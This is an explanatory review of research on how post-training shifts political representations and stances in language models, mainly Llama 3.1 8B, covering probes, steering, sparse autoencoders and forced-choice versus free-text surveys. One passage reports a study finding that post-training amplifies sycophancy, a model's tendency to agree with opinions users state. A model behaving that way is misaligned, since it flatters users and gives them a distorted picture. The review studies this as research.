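# How instruction tuning changes the political representations inside language models

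## Base models, chat models and three possible changes between them

A large language model is a neural network that generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers build it in two phases. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token across a very large collection of text, which produces a base model. Post-training, which covers all later training, adjusts the same network's weights to turn the base model into a chat model that answers questions and follows instructions as an assistant. Developers often label the chat version "instruct". Strictly, instruction tuning is one part of post-training, but many writers use the term for all of it.

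Base and chat models answer political questions differently. Given the opening words of a sentence about abortion or health care, a base model tends to continue in whatever voice the words suggest, often a partisan one, whereas a chat model tends to lay out several positions. Three changes inside the model could explain this difference. Post-training may have created political representations that the base model lacked, strengthened or weakened existing ones, or left them alone and changed only their effect on the text. There is little direct evidence, and most of it comes from a single model, Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta released in 2024 in base and chat versions, each with about eight billion weights.

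### How Llama 3.1 became a chat model

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta trained the Llama 3 family, focusing mainly on the largest model, which has 405 billion weights. A base model has no fixed format for a conversation, so Meta's engineers defined one. Special header tokens mark the sender and recipient of each message, and termination tokens mark when the turn passes to the other party.

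Human annotators compared responses to the same prompt from two different models and rated on a four-step scale how much they preferred the better one. Meta used these comparisons to train a reward model, a network that scores responses. For rejection sampling, the latest chat model typically generated 10 to 30 responses to a prompt, and Meta kept the one with the highest score.

The selected responses, together with synthetic examples for particular skills and a small amount of human-curated material, became the data for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In SFT the network trains on prompts paired with the responses it should give. The objective is still next-token prediction, but the loss counts only the tokens of the response. SFT therefore directly trains what the model writes as the assistant, but not its predictions of what users write.

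Direct preference optimisation (DPO) came next. As *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect training data, describes the method, DPO makes a preferred response likelier relative to a less preferred one. For a prompt q with preferred response y⁺ and rejected response y⁻, the loss is

−log σ( β [ log( π(y⁺|q) / π₀(y⁺|q) ) − log( π(y⁻|q) / π₀(y⁻|q) ) ] )

where π is the probability under the model in training, π₀ the probability under a frozen copy from before this stage, and σ the logistic function. The constant β, which Meta set to 0.1, governs how closely the model stays to the frozen copy.

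The formula does not refer to politics or any other subject, so a political effect has to come from the pairs. Meta's breakdown of its preference data lists general English (82% of comparisons), code, multilingual text, and reasoning and tools, but has no separate category for political topics. An outsider cannot tell from it what the annotators rewarded in an answer about abortion, for example. In later rounds, the engineers did steer the sampled responses towards a desired tone and style by using system prompts (standing instructions placed before the conversation), and they limited the share of examples with phrases such as "I'm sorry".

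Meta repeated the cycle six times, with fresh annotations each time, and averaged models from different runs at each stage. The recipe has no reinforcement-learning loop, in which a model generates responses, each response is scored, and the model's weights are adjusted to make high-scoring responses more likely. The reward model in Llama 3.1 only helps to select training examples. Meta tried one reinforcement-learning algorithm, PPO, but found that DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better, especially on tests of instruction following. In *The Neutral Mask*, which compares the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Tam (2026) points out that newer recipes differ, with the openly documented Tülu 3 adding reinforcement learning after SFT and DPO. Results from Llama 3.1 may not carry over to models with that extra stage. Meta's two released versions come from before the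 first round and after the last, so comparing them cannot by itself show whether a difference came from SFT or DPO.

### Information, stance and voice

A model can contain information about politics without expressing a political position, and it can express positions in the voices of different speakers. When an experiment measures only the information, or only the positions expressed in one voice, readers can easily mistake its results for evidence about the others.

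*The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) compares the information about party in a model's activations with the model's explicit answers, using 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress. The chat version of Llama 3.1 8B was right 64.4% of the time when asked for each author's party. A classifier that Tam trained on the model's internal activations reached an AUC of 0.945, meaning it would score a randomly chosen Republican tweet above a randomly chosen Democratic one in 94.5% of pairs. The two figures are on different scales. Many tweets also have no partisan content, which especially lowers the accuracy figure, and the classifier learned from labelled examples while the model answered without any. Even so, the gap suggests that the activations hold more information about party than the model's explicit answers convey.

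A stance is the position (support, oppose or neutral) that a piece of generated text takes on a contested question. In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) measured political information and evaluation separately. They built a liberal–conservative axis and a good–bad axis from the same chat model's activations and placed 9,493 common words on both. With no system prompt, the words' positions on the two axes were unrelated (r = 0.02), and a prompt to respond as a helpful AI assistant produced only a weak link (r = 0.21). Under a prompt to respond as a liberal Democrat, words closer to the liberal end also tended to be closer to "good" (r = 0.75). Under a conservative Republican prompt, words closer to the conservative end did (r = 0.79). The model could therefore place words politically without ranking them morally, and it linked the two strongly only when given a partisan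 persona. The experiment varied the prompts and not the training, so it distinguishes two things that post-training might alter, information and evaluation, but doesn't show which of them it did alter.

Voice is how the model delivers or avoids a stance. Tam's base model continued a sentence about the American Civil Liberties Union in the first person plural, as if the organisation were writing, while the chat model described the organisation from outside and listed its causes. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) avoids the phrase "I believe" when it tests a base model, on the ground that post-training establishes the convention that "I" means the user and "you" means the model. Voice and stance are hard to distinguish from answers alone, because a neutral response can reflect either a weaker leaning or just a more reserved manner. In *Whose Side Are You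 On?* (2026), a benchmark built on politicians' social media posts, the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B responded neutrally in 11.4% of cases and the base version in 0%.

### Tools for reading and changing activations

To study a model's internal representations instead of its answers, researchers use the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of a token's initial embedding and the outputs of all layers so far. Each layer reads from this vector and adds its own result, which stays there unless a later layer removes it. In Llama 3.1 8B, the vector has 4,096 coordinates and passes through 32 layers. Its value at a given layer and token is called the activation, h.

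A single coordinate of a model's activation space may have no meaning on its own, because rotating the whole space, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Researchers therefore look for directions. For the same reason, the axes of two independently trained networks may not correspond. A chat model starts from its base model's weights, so it is reasonable to compare directions between the two, but further training could still have moved them.

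A political direction, w, is a direction along which left-leaning and right-leaning text separate. The usual way to find one is with a probe, a simple classifier or regression that learns to predict a label such as party from activations. The political score of an activation is its dot product with the direction:

s = h · w

In Tam's work, positive scores are Republican and negative scores are Democratic. At layer 18, the Democratic tweets averaged −0.086 and the Republican tweets averaged 0.080. Earlier, *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) reported political probes on Llama 3.1 8B with accuracies of up to 0.90. Those probes used attention heads (components inside a layer) instead of the residual stream.

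A successful probe shows that activations contain enough information to predict the label, but it does not show whether later layers use that information. A single direction may also be too simple to capture partisanship. When Tam replaced the trained probe with the difference between the two parties' average activations, the AUC at layer 18 fell from 0.945 to 0.715. Tam interprets this drop as a sign that partisanship occupies more than one dimension. The drop could also come from correlated variation in unrelated features, which only the trained probe can correct for.

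Steering tests for use. The experimenter adds a vector v to the activation while the model generates text, and looks for a change in the text:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength and sign of the push. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam used fixed values of ±3 and ±6. *The Amplifying Mirror* used a push of 15–30% of the activation vector's length, and Kozlowski and colleagues used 33%. The push changes the score by α(v · w) regardless of what the model then writes, so only the text can show whether later layers respond. In ablation, a related test, the experimenter removes the component of h along w.

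A sparse autoencoder (SAE) breaks an activation into many learned directions, of which only a few are active at once:

h ≈ Σ zᵢdᵢ + b

Each dᵢ is the direction of one feature, zᵢ is how strongly that feature is active, and b is a constant vector. Tam trained a decomposition with 32,768 features, 64 of which are active on any given input. Feature i contributes zᵢ(dᵢ · w) to the political score, so we can trace a change in the score between two models to particular features.

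Model diffing means comparing the internals of two related models to find what training changed. The simplest way is to compute a direction for the same concept in each model and measure the angle between the two. Du, Li and colleagues (2025) did this for truthfulness and refusal, but not for politics, in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues take a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on the model before fine-tuning and fine-tune the SAE as well, to see which of its features change.

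A crosscoder learns one sparse dictionary for both models at once. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the tool, and Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, write the version for a base model (B) and a chat model (C) as

hᴮ ≈ Σ fᵢdᵢᴮ + bᴮ  and  hᶜ ≈ Σ fᵢdᵢᶜ + bᶜ

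Both models share the activation strength fᵢ of each dictionary entry, or latent, but its direction can differ between the base model (dᵢᴮ) and the chat model (dᵢᶜ). A latent seems to exist only in the chat model if dᵢᴮ is close to zero and dᵢᶜ is large, but the original training loss can shrink dᵢᴮ to zero even when the base model represents the concept.

### The three views

According to the new-structure view, post-training creates political directions, so the chat model separates left from right along an axis that the base model does not have or does not use. Refusal of harmful requests provides a precedent outside politics. Du and colleagues found very little similarity between the refusal direction in base Llama 3.1 8B and the one in its chat version. But the truthfulness direction was nearly the same in both, so findings about one concept do not necessarily apply to another.

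On the reweighting view, pretraining supplies the direction and post-training changes how strongly it is active, by spreading the scores out, squeezing them together or shifting them all to one side. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with an opinion the user has stated, provides an analogy. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* compares the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B and finds the mechanism already present in the base model. Post-training amplified the components that carry the stated opinion and left those that retrieve the answer almost unchanged.

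On the changed-expression view, instruction tuning preserves both the direction and the scores, but later layers use the scores less when producing text. Tam takes this view of Llama 3.1 8B, arguing that post-training leaves the model's partisan direction in place but cuts the path from it to the output.

Many researchers lean towards the accounts in which chat models learned most of their capabilities in pretraining, partly because post-training uses far less compute. Minder and colleagues note that several earlier studies describe fine-tuning as repurposing existing capabilities more than creating new ones, but that conclusive evidence for this is still missing.

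### A toy example

Suppose an activation has only two coordinates and the base model's political direction is w = (1, 0), so the score s is the first coordinate. A left-leaning, a neutral and a right-leaning prompt produce the activations (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (+1, 0), with scores of −1, 0 and +1. Later layers turn the score into a stance, y = rs, where r is a readout weight. In the base model r = 1, so each prompt's stance equals its score, and the second coordinate is unused.

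After post-training, the same prompts give stances of −0.1, 0 and +0.1, all close to neutral. At least three changes inside the model would produce these texts.

*The axis changes.* The prompts now produce the activations (0, −0.1), (0, 0) and (0, +0.1), and later layers use only the second coordinate. The political direction has become (0, 1), at right angles to the old one. A probe from the base model scores all three prompts at 0. Adding (1, 0) to the neutral prompt's activation doesn't change the text, while adding (0, 1) moves its stance from 0 to +1.

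*The spread changes.* The activations are (−0.1, 0), (0, 0) and (+0.1, 0), and r is still 1. The base model's probe ranks the texts correctly, and adding (1, 0) moves the neutral text to +1, as it would in the base model. Reweighting can also include an offset. If training subtracted another 0.5 from every score, the scores would be −0.6, −0.5 and −0.4. The old probe would still rank the texts correctly, with a perfect AUC, but with its cut-off at zero it would label all three left-wing.

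*The readout changes.* The activations are the same as in the base model, so the base model's probe works as well as it did before, but r has dropped to 0.1. Adding (1, 0) to the neutral prompt's activation now moves the stance only to +0.1.

The example also shows how a result can be misread depending on which model's axis the experimenter uses. When the axis changes, scores along (1, 0) range over 2 units in the base model and 0 in the chat model, which looks like a collapse. Scores along (0, 1) range over 0 units in the base model and 0.2 in the chat model, which looks like growth. Comparing spreads means little until a probe has been shown to work in both models. For this reason, Tam, who measured both versions of Llama 3.1 8B on an axis learned from the chat version, warns against reading the base model's scores as partisan.

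The other concerns the size of the push. If the experimenter doubles the existing score instead of adding a fixed amount, the stance for the right-leaning prompt goes from +0.1 to +0.2 whether the spread or the readout has changed, so the experimenter can no longer use steering to tell which one it was.

The three alterations can also occur together. Scores that run from −0.5 to +0.5 with a readout weight of 0.2 give the same nearly neutral texts again, and the axis could have turned by a few degrees as well. Real measurements may therefore fall between the pure cases, for which the predictions are:

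| Test | New structure (axis altered) | Reweighting (offset or spread altered) | Changed expression (readout altered) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained within each model | Finds different directions; fails in the base model if it had none | Works in both, same direction | Works in both, same direction |
| Probe moved from one model to the other | Fails | Ranks texts correctly; the cut-off may be wrong | Works unchanged |
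| Spread of scores on the base model's axis | Collapses, whatever the spread on the new axis | Narrower, wider or shifted | Unchanged |
| Steering the chat model with a fixed push | Base model's vector has no effect; chat model's own vector works | Works as strongly as in the base model | Weak or no effect |

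## How political answers differ between base and chat models

In the toy example, post-training pushed every stance towards neutral, but real chat models are less uniform. Most of them answer further to the left than their base models when a question allows only "support" or "oppose", but they mostly produce balanced text when a prompt lets them write freely. Any explanation of what changed inside the model has to account for both results. Almost all the evidence for these results comes from answers rather than activations, and much of it comes from models other than Llama 3.1 8B.

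### A voter survey given to base and chat models

Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, tested the base and chat versions of Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They used policy questions from the 2022 and 2024 Cooperative Election Study, a survey of about 60,000 US voters in each of those years. The 2022 set has 46 questions on subjects such as abortion, gun control, immigration and health care. In their standard prompt, they told the model to pretend to be a US voter and answer in one word, usually "Support" or "Oppose".

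Each model answered every question ten times, five with "Support" listed first and five with "Oppose" first, and the researchers kept its most common answer. To put models and people on one scale, they ran a principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of answers that captures the most variation between respondents. In 2022 this dimension captured 32% of the variation. Strong Democrats averaged −3.06 on it and strong Republicans about +4.2.

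In both years, the base models scored within about a point of voters who identify with neither party. The one exception was Llama 3.1 70B in 2022, which scored −1.73, between weak and strong Democrats. The chat versions clustered around −2.75 in 2022. In 2024 they scored between −1.84 and −2.66, compared with an average of −2.53 for strong Democrats.

| Model | Leftward shift, 2022 | Leftward shift, 2024 | Conservative answers, base (2022) | Conservative answers, chat (2022) |
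|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 3 | 2.9 | 2.4 | 17 of 41 | 9 of 42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.0 | 1.6 | 12 of 46 | 8 of 46 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.4 | 3.0 | 21 of 45 | 9 of 46 |

The counts in the last two columns were calculated from the percentages and variances that Aldahoul and colleagues published. The totals differ because some models gave no valid answer to some questions. A shift can reflect a change in only a few answers. Llama's one-point move in 2022, for example, is a net change of four answers.

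The comparison excludes a fourth pair, Mistral Nemo, because its base version always chose whichever option came first. Reversing the options switched it from supporting every policy to opposing every policy. The other three base models gave the same most common answer under both orders at least 85% of the time.

Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that post-training "introduced or substantially amplified" the partisan pattern, and that pretraining data is not its main source. This wording allows for post-training either creating new political structure in the model or reweighting structure that was already there, and the model's answers alone cannot distinguish the two. The conclusion also rests on the assumption that a base model's score near the centre reflects its political leaning.

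### What a base model's score near the centre means

A base model can score near the centre without expressing moderate positions. A model that answered each of the 46 questions by coin toss would give 23 conservative answers on average, with a standard deviation of about 3.4, so any total from 16 to 30 would be unremarkable. The totals for base Qwen and base Falcon are consistent with coin tosses. Base Llama's total of 12 is more than three standard deviations below an even split, so Llama's answers already leaned left before post-training.

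The order check provides evidence against random answering, since random answers would match across the two orders only about half the time. But it can't detect a tendency to choose one word. A model that answered "Support" to every question would match every time, and its score would depend on how many questions describe a conservative policy.

Some models give nearly the same answer whatever the question. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) recorded how likely models were to answer "yes" to 1,222 questions. The base version of OLMo, an openly documented model family, answered "no" to every one, and its chat version answered "yes" to only 66. The 70-billion-parameter base version of Llama gave "yes" an average probability of 55%, with a standard deviation of only 9 percentage points, so its answers depended little on the question. The chat version had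 a similar average, 50%, but a standard deviation of 41 points, because it gave "yes" a high probability on some questions and a low one on others. In the 8-billion-parameter pair, the standard deviation rose less, from 23 points to 38. Recording only the most likely answer hides this difference, because a 55% "yes" then counts as much as a 99% "yes".

Some of the measured shift may therefore come from chat models responding more to the content of the questions, and not from a change in political leaning. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) makes a similar point about the Political Compass, a popular online test with an economic and a social axis. In its design, models that ignore the content of the questions score near the centre, so such a score mainly indicates a weak signal. Other researchers have given up on surveying base models. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political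 Parties* (2026) cites work that found the method unusable because the answers varied too much with the wording of the prompt.

A base model's central score on a political survey does not show that its pretraining was politically balanced. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) found more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in both pretraining and post-training data. A base model could have learned a left-leaning association that a survey prompt fails to bring out.

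Aldahoul and colleagues also report, as an exploratory finding, that the models' answers were more consistent after post-training. They interpret this as a sign that post-training organises a model's positions into a more coherent profile. They scored each conservative answer as +1 and each liberal answer as −1, and used the variance of the scores to measure inconsistency. From base to chat model, the variance fell from 0.97 to 0.67 for Falcon, from 0.77 to 0.57 for Llama and from 1.00 to 0.63 for Qwen.

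But with this coding the variance depends only on the balance between liberal and conservative answers. Every answer squared equals 1, so

variance = 1 − m²

where m is the mean answer. If a model gives 23 conservative and 23 liberal answers, m is 0 and the variance is 1. If it gives 7 conservative and 39 liberal answers, m is (7 − 39)/46, or about −0.70, and the variance is about 0.52. Any model that moves away from an even split becomes more "consistent" on this measure, whichever way it moves and whether or not its answers fit together. The fall in Qwen's variance is the drop from 21 conservative answers to 9, expressed in another unit. A separate test of coherence would have to check something else, such as whether a model keeps its position when the question is reworded.

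Chat models' scores are much more certain than base models' scores. All 41 models that Aldahoul and colleagues placed on the 2022 scale fell on the Democratic side. Because the base scores are uncertain, the difference between the two is a poor measure of how far training moved a model's political leaning.

### Evidence from written answers

In *Only a Little to the Left*, Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) tested eleven models on 89 statements from the Political Compass Test and the World Values Survey, an academic survey of social attitudes. They presented each statement in its original wording, in a paraphrase and in a version that expressed the opposite political view. They used ten prompts, most of which asked for a written response and only one for a number from 1 to 5. They ran each combination three times, which produced 88,110 responses.

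A classifier then labelled each response as agreeing, disagreeing, neutral or unrelated. The bias score is

B = ½ [ (A_R − D_R) − (A_L − D_L) ]

where A_R and D_R are the shares of responses that agree and disagree with right-leaning statements, and A_L and D_L are the same shares for left-leaning statements. Neutral responses count towards the total, so they pull the score towards zero. The scale runs from −1 (left) to +1 (right). A model that agreed with everything would score ½(1 − 1) = 0, which stops a tendency to agree from looking like a political lean. It also means that an indiscriminate base model lands in the centre again.

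The base models all scored around zero. In each of the three open-weight families (Falcon, Llama 2 and Mistral), the chat versions scored further left, and no model was clearly on the right. But the base models' confidence intervals were much wider, because many of their responses were unrelated to the statement or too unclear to classify. Changing the prompt also changed the sign of some scores. The base version of Llama 2 7B scored moderately left when asked to "give your opinion" but far to the right when asked to "please respond", while its chat version stayed on the left. An average near zero can therefore combine strong leanings in opposite directions.

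The choice of statements affected the chat models too. GPT-3.5 agreed with a right-leaning statement from the Political Compass Test, that people who refuse available work should not expect society's support. It also agreed with a left-leaning World Values Survey item on the same subject, that the government should take more responsibility for ensuring that everyone is provided for. Faulborn and colleagues found that the Political Compass Test exaggerated the left lean of some models, including GPT-3.5.

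An earlier study, *Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai and colleagues, 2024), compared answers about candidates instead of policies. During the 2024 US presidential campaign, it had each model choose between Joe Biden and Donald Trump 100 times. The chat versions of Llama 3 70B, Mixtral 8×7B and Qwen 1.5 72B chose Biden every time. So did base Qwen, but base Llama chose him 85 times and base Mixtral 47 times. All 15 of base Llama's choices for Trump came when his name was listed first, so position bias accounts for at least part of the difference between the two Llama versions.

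The same team asked open-ended questions about the candidates' policies on 45 topics and scored the tone of the responses with a word-based sentiment tool. Both kinds of model wrote more positively about Biden's policies, but the gap was wider in the chat models:

| Question asked about | Gap in Biden's favour, base | Gap in Biden's favour, chat |
|---|---|---|
| The candidate's policies in general | 0.127 | 0.184 |
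| Positive effects of the policies | 0.070 | 0.159 |
| Negative effects of the policies | 0.012 | 0.117 |

Sentiment is an imperfect measure of stance. An accurate description of deportation policy may contain more negative words than one of clean-energy subsidies, whatever position the text takes. Base and chat models answered the same questions, which removes some of this problem, though the chat models may also have stayed closer to the subject. In these results, the base models lean the same way as the chat models, but more weakly. This fits better with post-training amplifying an existing lean than with post-training creating one.

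### Forced choice against free text

*The Neutral Mask* seems to contradict all of these findings. Tam had the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B complete 84 sentence openings, only some of them political. For "Medicare for All would", the base model predicted a disaster for the American people, while the chat model described the proposal. For "Abortion access in America should be", the base model continued with "a right, not a privilege", while the chat model called the subject complex and sensitive, then listed arguments on each side. Both models gave similar advice on a control question about cooking steak. Tam describes the chat model's output as neutral on every prompt.

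Her explanation is that a forced-choice question, which offers only fixed answers, prevents a balanced response. A model that would otherwise set out both sides has to pick one when asked whether the government should regulate corporations more. Its default choices may "happen to correlate" with positions the questionnaire counts as liberal. On this account, the left lean in earlier studies could be a product of the format rather than evidence of a political orientation.

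A two-option question can't record a balanced answer, but this limit doesn't explain why chat models' forced answers fall so consistently on one side. If the models had no political leaning, their forced choices should scatter, yet models from developers in several countries choose left-leaning answers. A default that recurs across companies and questionnaires is hard to distinguish from a leaning, unless it disappears when the model can write freely.

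Aldahoul and colleagues tested whether their prompt had shaped the models' answers. They removed the instruction to pretend to be a voter and, in a separate test, told models to answer "as an LLM". They measured agreement with the original answers using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Among the 33 models that still took a position on at least half the questions, kappa averaged 0.72 without the voter instruction and 0.62 with the "as an LLM" instruction. For the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 0.83 and 0.63.

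Role-play is therefore not the main cause of the lean, but both variations still asked for a choice between support and oppose, so they don't test Tam's argument about format. Some models also changed their answers much more than average. Llama 3.1 70B had a kappa of only 0.32 and Falcon 3 had one of 0.40 when the prompt addressed them as language models, and both were in the base-and-chat comparison. Refusals count as changed answers here, so these low values don't necessarily mean that the models switched between support and oppose.

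Free-text responses are a better test. The same researchers took 1,019 political conversations that real users had held with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and gave the users' opening questions to five newer chat models. Three other language models judged whether each response was liberal, conservative or neutral, and all three gave valid judgements for 883 conversations. Most responses were neutral, as expected from Tam's argument, and most of the rest were liberal. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, was neutral in 79.6% of cases, liberal in 17.6% and conservative in 2.8%. Mistral Large 3 was neutral in 64.4%, liberal in 29.6% and conservative in 6.0%. Even Grok 4.1 Fast, which had the highest conservative share, gave more liberal responses (20.4%) than conservative ones (13.4%).

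The judges agreed only modestly (an average kappa of 0.38), and they may share leanings with the models they assessed. The test also had no base models, so it can't show that post-training caused the pattern, but it does make it unlikely that the pattern is purely an artefact of format. *PoliticsBench* (2026) found a similar pattern in role-play conversations over several turns, where seven of eight models scored between 19 and 39 on a scale from −100 (conservative) to +100 (liberal). The written responses that Faulborn and colleagues collected lean in the same direction, although a prompt that presents a statement for comment still presses the model to take a position more than an unfinished sentence does.

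Research on other subjects shows why testing with a single answer format is not enough. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) tested the geopolitical preferences of seven post-trained models, first with a forced answer and then by letting them reason freely before choosing. The direction of preference matched in six models, and the seventh was close to neutral both times, but the models still had to pick an option after reasoning. In *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), removing the fixed options made a large difference to measured gender bias. Mistral 7B had the highest bias score of the models tested on closed questions (16.4%) and the lowest on open ones (1.4%). The paper cautions that the lower score does not prove that the underlying bias is smaller, partly because expressions of uncertainty counted as "unknown".

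The political results are consistent if we separate how often a model takes a side from which side it takes. Forced-choice questions measure only which side a model takes, while Tam's sentence openings mainly measure how often it takes one. *Whose Side Are You On?* gives some support for this distinction. The share of neutral responses rose from 3.1% in the base version of Gemma 3 12B to 22.1% in the chat version, and from 5.1% to 16.2% in Qwen 2.5 14B. Gemma's overall agreement score fell from 60.8% to 49.5%, but with neutral and unsure responses removed it hardly changed, going from 67.8% to 68.2%. In Gemma, post-training seems to have added neutral responses without much effect on the others.

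A smaller readout weight could explain why chat models write more neutral text, but it would not by itself move a model from the centre to the left. If the shift in forced answers is real, something must also have added an offset, either in the political scores or in the later layers that turn scores into answers. If base models score near the centre mostly because their answers depend little on the questions, the offset may have existed before instruction tuning.

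### Neutrality as a training aim

*Whose Side Are You On?* suggests that the rise in neutral answers reflects developers' efforts to encourage political neutrality, but the benchmark compares finished models and has no direct evidence of what developers rewarded. Meta's account of Llama 3 doesn't settle whether the rise was deliberate in that model family either.

Aims can also change between versions of a product, and a model can become more neutral without becoming more balanced. In the original conversations that Aldahoul and colleagues collected, the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 gave 16.8% liberal and 8.2% conservative responses. The June 2023 version was neutral 86.7% of the time, but only 1.9% of its responses were conservative, so its net liberal lean was about the same. GPT-4 was closer to balanced, with 12.1% liberal and 10.0% conservative responses. Each version answered different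 users, so some of these differences may come from the questions.

The base-and-chat pairs in this literature are mostly open models from 2023 and 2024. If a developer has since trained a model specifically to be even-handed, its forced-choice answers could move towards the centre, or it could stop giving them. For example, GLM 5 Turbo, a more recent chat model, gave no usable "support" or "oppose" answer to any question on the 2022 survey by default. When told to pretend to be a voter, it was among the most liberal models, to the left of the average strong Democrat.

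## The view that post-training changes only how political stance is expressed

According to the changed-expression view, the chat model writes balanced text because post-training changes how later layers use the model's political scores, but not the scores themselves. The most direct evidence comes from *The Neutral Mask*, which Tam published in June 2026. In the first version, she attributed the change to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to earn a high reward from a scorer built on people's preferences. The revised version uses the broader term "alignment training", which fits better because Llama 3.1's training had no reinforcement-learning loop.

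### How Tam trained the partisan probe

Tam took her partisan axis from her earlier study, *The Amplifying Mirror*. She ran its 190,491 congressional tweets through the chat model, recorded the activation at each tweet's last token, and trained a linear probe at every layer to predict the author's party. She preferred tweets to voting records because language models generate language, and a voting score carries no information about how partisans use it.

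To check that the probe had not just memorised its examples, she used five-fold cross-validation, training it on four fifths of the tweets, testing it on the rest, and repeating this until every tweet had been tested. At layer 18 the cross-validated AUC was 0.935, slightly below her headline figure of 0.945. The average Republican and Democratic scores were 1.94 standard deviations apart.

Since the label is the author's party, the probe can use anything that distinguishes Republican from Democratic tweets, including tone, format and favourite subjects as well as positions on policy. Tam acknowledges that her axis may not match other notions of political leaning.

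### Scores on 84 prompts

In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam gave both models the same 84 sentence openings and measured their layer-18 activations along the chat model's axis. She also decomposed the activations with a sparse autoencoder.

| Measure | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | −0.5 | −0.011 |
| Highest score | 1.253 | 0.388 |
| Standard deviation of scores | 0.235 | 0.07 |
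| Distinct SAE features active on at least one prompt | 706 | 244 |
| Five policy features | Active on some prompts | Inactive on all 84 |

The standard deviation of the chat model's scores is less than a third of the base model's, though a few prompts probably produced much of the base model's spread. If the base model's average score was close to the chat model's average of 0.169, the base model's highest- and lowest-scoring prompts alone account for about a third of its variance.

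The reweighting view predicts a narrower spread, which a change in the readout alone would not produce. Tam describes the narrowing as a compression of the partisan signal, yet she concludes that post-training cut the link between the signal and the text. The scores cannot establish that conclusion, so it depends on the feature analysis and especially on steering.

### Policy features and a feature for formal writing

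In the earlier study, Tam examined the ten SAE features that carried the most weight in predicting party. Five had recognisable ideological content. One was active on tweets attacking the Biden administration over tax collection, immigration enforcement, censorship and energy, and the thirty tweets that activated it most were all Republican. Another was active on tweets about voting rights and the defence of democracy, and its top thirty were all Democratic.

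These policy features were occasionally active in the base model but never in the chat model. Tam takes this as a sign that the chat model's scores do not come from policy content, although other researchers question how much can be inferred from the lack of activation. The SAE also misses part of the signal at this layer, where a probe trained on SAE features reaches an AUC of 0.911 instead of 0.935.

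The counts of distinct features show that the chat model's activations are more similar across prompts than the base model's. With 64 active features per prompt, there are 5,376 activations over the whole set, so each distinct feature was active on an average of about 8 prompts in the base model and about 22 in the chat model. The set includes scientific and everyday subjects as well as political ones, so the similarity may come from a common way of answering and have little to do with politics.

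The chat model's average score of 0.169 seems to put it on the Republican side. Tam traced that offset by splitting the score into three parts:

s = b · w + Σ zᵢ(dᵢ · w) + e · w

0.169 ≈ 0.114 + 0.041 + 0.014

Here e is the part of the activation that the SAE does not reconstruct. The SAE's constant vector, b, contributes two thirds of the offset. This vector is the same for every prompt and reflects where congressional tweets fall on the axis, so it carries no information about how the chat model represents a particular question.

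The 0.041 from the features is the difference between two larger sums. On a typical prompt, about 34 features push the score towards the Republican side by a total of 0.232, and about 30 push it towards the Democratic side by 0.191. Feature 32143 made the largest single contribution on 83 of the 84 prompts, all but the one about cooking steak. Its contribution is about 0.03, the product of its average activation of 1.2 and its alignment of 0.027 with the axis.

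Tam read the tweets that most activate this feature. Their subjects range from Afghanistan to fentanyl, but they share a format, with numbered items, lettered sub-points, and citations of sources and statistics. Eighteen of the twenty tweets she classified were Republican. She thinks that the feature tracks formal register, which post-training encourages, and that it points to the right only because Republicans used this format more often in her data.

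Her figure of 79.4% for the feature's share of the total feature contribution could mislead, because that total is the small amount left after rightward and leftward contributions offset each other. The feature supplies only about 14% of the rightward contributions. Still, the analysis makes it hard to interpret the chat model's positive scores as conservatism.

*The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) gives some support to the emphasis on style by showing that training on preferred answers can act largely on presentation. The study trained an adapter that adjusts the SAE features of Gemma 2 2B, a small chat model from Google, to satisfy general human preferences. The adapter reduced its loss mostly through features for presentation, and much less through features for concepts such as honesty. Neither the preferences nor the features were specifically political.

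### Steering single features

In her causal test, Tam pushed both models along the same six directions at layer 18: two policy features, three register features and, as a control, the whole partisan direction. She used 12 prompts and five strengths from −6 to 6 for each direction, which produced 360 texts from each model.

At strength 6, the anti-Biden feature raised the score by 1.46 and the progressive feature lowered it by 1.28. Of the three register features, feature 32143 raised it by only 0.44, but the other two changed it by 1.29 and −1.16, almost as much as the policy features did. One of those two is active on tweets about energy, taxes and spending, so the policy and register features are less distinct than their labels suggest.

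The shifts were identical in the two models. Tam counts this as evidence that the chat model's representation still moves, but adding the same vector to both models guarantees identical shifts, so evidence for that claim has to come from the texts.

The base and chat models' responses differed considerably. Tam had both models complete a sentence about diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes in the federal government. When pushed along the anti-Biden feature, the base model called the programmes a joke and claimed they were really about race. When pushed along the progressive feature, it called them a moral imperative and a strategic necessity. The chat model described what the programmes are designed to do in both cases, with only a slight change of framing.

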